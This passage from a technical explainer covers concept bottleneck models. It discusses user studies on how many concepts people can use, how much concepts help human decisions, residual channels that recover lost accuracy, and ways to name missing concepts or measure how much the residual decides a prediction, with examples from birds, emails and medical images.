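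The result may differ from the one on birds for several reasons. Radiologists share a vocabulary for the findings that lead to a diagnosis, while crowdworkers recorded the bird attributes. The disease labels in this dataset also come from the same reports as the concept labels, as Rafferty and colleagues mention in their earlier paper. A report that mentions an effusion usually produces both the concept "effusion" and the label "pleural effusion", which is partly why the concepts predict the label. XCBs also take their concepts from reports, whereas the best bird concepts came from a network that had learned to tell the species apart. Nobody has yet compared a radiologist's list with concepts from such a network on these X-rays.

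### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants from an online labour platform to test how many concepts people can handle. Most participants marked which concepts were present in ten images. They then guessed which of four scene types a model had predicted, using a score for each scene type based on the concepts they had marked. Another group saw example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

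| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People with longer lists spent less time on each concept and missed more of them. The concepts were also little more helpful than example images. When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each explanation was correct, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but 16 was the most popular choice, and nearly three quarters of participants wanted 16 or fewer.

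The limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to check for one image, not to the model's full list. Radiologists could probably manage more, because they would recognise findings in their own field better than these participants recognised parts of scenes.

### Whether concepts help people decide

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 705 people used CBMs with six concepts. About half classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the others sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person saw ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly, so the model alone would have scored 80%.

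| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Both kinds of concept support were significantly better than no support, but not significantly better than the label alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who made changes may have been more attentive, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the increase, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

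A sparrow's striped chest is easy to see, while email concepts such as "time pressure" require judgement. People changed 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow concepts and 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts. They also changed 5% of the correct sparrow concepts and 9% of the correct email concepts. A builder who relies on people to correct the model should therefore give a lot of weight to how easily users recognise a concept, even if it is slightly less predictive. The participants were not specialists and each task had only two classes, so a clinic would need its own trial.

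### Adding a residual channel

If the CBM still falls well short of a black-box model after the review, a residual channel can supply the missing information without naming it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do this in their hybrid model, PCBM-h. They train the concept model first and freeze it. They then train a linear function r of the backbone's features z to correct its errors:

score = g(c) + r(z)

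Here g is the label predictor and c contains the concept scores. The concept weights stay the same, and the builder can remove r at any time.

| Dataset and measure | Concepts only | With residual | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| CUB, accuracy | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions, AUC | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| ISIC skin lesions, AUC | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

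The residual r recovers most of the lost performance, but this isn't evidence that the concepts are good, because r could do the same with almost any concepts. The concept scores in this model are linear in the features, so adding r makes the whole model an ordinary linear classifier on those features, and r can make up for whatever the concepts lack.

A residual can also keep a shortcut that the specialists have removed from the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by deleting a known shortcut concept and rescaling the remaining weights. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points without a residual and by 5.8 points with one. But in their study with 30 people, the gains were nearly equal (9.9 and 9.4 points), so the size of this problem is uncertain.

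Independent researchers found smaller benefits. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the same kind of residual improved predictions slightly and had no significant effect on how much correcting concepts helped. The researchers had picked datasets where corrections to the simpler model worked poorly. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports large gains over models without leakage when the concept set is incomplete, and only slight gains when it is complete. This fits the purpose of a residual, and it means a large gain is a sign of missing concepts.

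Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, put the extra information in the concept layer itself. They trained 112 named bird attributes together with 144 unnamed units, most of the time keeping only the most active half of the unnamed ones. The prediction is

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x)

where c(x) contains all 256 values and θ(x) contains their weights, which a network computes separately for each image. The error on CUB fell from 19.9% to 17.7%. With only 16 unnamed units, it was 18.3%, so a few units provided most of the gain. But the weights may explain some of it too. Since they depend on the image, they can carry information about the species even if the unnamed units do not, and a reader can't learn one fixed set of weights for each species.

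### Turning the residual into named concepts

A residual can also serve as a temporary tool for finding missing concepts. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with Res-CBM, which uses CLIP's shared space for images and text:

1. Train a label predictor on the named concepts.
2. Add a small number of unnamed vectors, such as 10, and train them to supply what the named concepts lack.
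3. Replace one unnamed vector with a new vector v, which learns to predict the label while staying close to words in a large candidate list.
4. Name v after a nearby word, add it to the concepts and repeat until no unnamed vectors remain.

The loss that keeps v near the words is

L_sim = 1 − (average cosine similarity between v and its five closest words)

If this loss has too little weight, v ends up far from any word, and if it has too much, v moves to a nearby word whether or not that word helps predict the label.

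Shang and colleagues compared Res-CBM with CBMs that use human-annotated attributes. The first five rows of the table are for data from LAD, an image collection with labelled attributes. The last column shows results for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features.

| Dataset | Before adding concepts | After | Best CBM with annotated attributes | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
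| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% |

Res-CBM did better than the annotated attributes on everything except birds. Its candidate list consists of everyday nouns and adjectives, which rarely describe the differences between similar species. Shang and colleagues suggest a specialised list for such tasks, and medical images would need one too.

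The new names also need review. Res-CBM found the concept "nectar", which helped it distinguish honeybees from dragonflies. Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees gather nectar from flowers, so the vector may well detect flowers. A vector close to a word can also contain information that the word doesn't convey. The builder can test for this by replacing the vector with the word's text vector, refitting the label predictor and checking whether accuracy falls.

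Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for missing concepts through contradictions between the known ones. On the Earth's surface, moving away from the North Pole brings a traveller closer to the South Pole. Going underground shortens the distance to both, which makes no sense to someone who has no concept of depth. Their method compares pairs of known concepts with the units of a sparse autoencoder, weighting each direction by its effect on a black-box model's prediction. A unit j contradicts the known concepts r and l when

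sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj)

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unit. Units with strong contradictions are good candidates to show an expert, but a missing concept does not always cause one. In their simulated flat world, depth still affects the label but is unrelated to the two known distances, so no contradiction is expected.

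### Measuring how much the residual decides

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often a prediction stays the same when the residual no longer depends on the image:

SIS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ȳᵢ]

The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of test images for which the normal prediction, yᵢ, matches ȳᵢ, the prediction after averaging over the residual values of the training images. An SIS of 1 means that the residual never changes the predicted label. With 1,000 test images and an SIS of 60%, the usual 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. Debot and Marra give a margin of two points, but the inequality they cite only supports a margin of about four.

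The gain in accuracy understates how many predictions the residual changes. Suppose that adding a residual raises accuracy on 1,000 images from 82% to 90%. It could do this by correcting 105 wrong predictions, making 25 correct ones wrong and replacing 10 wrong ones with other wrong ones. The residual would then have changed 14% of the predictions, for an SIS of 86%, while accuracy rose by only eight points.

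When Debot and Marra trained models only for accuracy, the models relied heavily on the residual, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. They then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the residual. On a task that asks whether a face in CelebA looks young, the penalty moved a linear model's largest weights from the residual's unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so the residual in that model was mostly unnecessary. A builder should train with such a penalty before concluding that the concepts are insufficient.

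A linear label predictor may also use the residual to represent combinations of concepts. In that case, a nonlinear predictor or a named combination is the better remedy.

### Choosing what to do about the gap

The builder and the experts should look at the images that the black-box model gets right and the CBM gets wrong, because a three-point gap in performance may come from harmless confusions or from missed melanomas.

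**Accepting lower accuracy** is reasonable when the extra errors do little harm or when a person checks every case. People may recover some of the lost accuracy by correcting the concepts, as some did with the sparrows.

**Adding a residual channel** suits cases where the errors matter and users can accept a partly unexplained prediction. The builder should report accuracy with and without the residual, give the SIS, and show the residual's contribution to each prediction next to those of the concepts. Alternatively, the builder can use the residual only as a warning. In the example with 1,000 images, the model could refer the 140 images where the two predictions differ to a person and label the other 860 from the concepts alone. It would label 795 of those correctly, or 92%.

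**Collecting other data** is the best option when experts can name a missing concept that the image does not show. An earlier X-ray can show whether a joint has changed, and a clinician can enter whether it feels warm. Since people will not always enter these values, the builder can train one label predictor with the extra concept and another without it, and use the first only when the value is available.

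**Giving up the bottleneck.** If the residual determines the prediction in a large share of cases, the concept scores no longer explain the model well, and users may trust them too much. A carefully tested black-box model is then less misleading. Heat maps of important pixels are a poor substitute for concepts, though. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologist gave most explanations from three heat-map methods a score of 0 out of 3, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.
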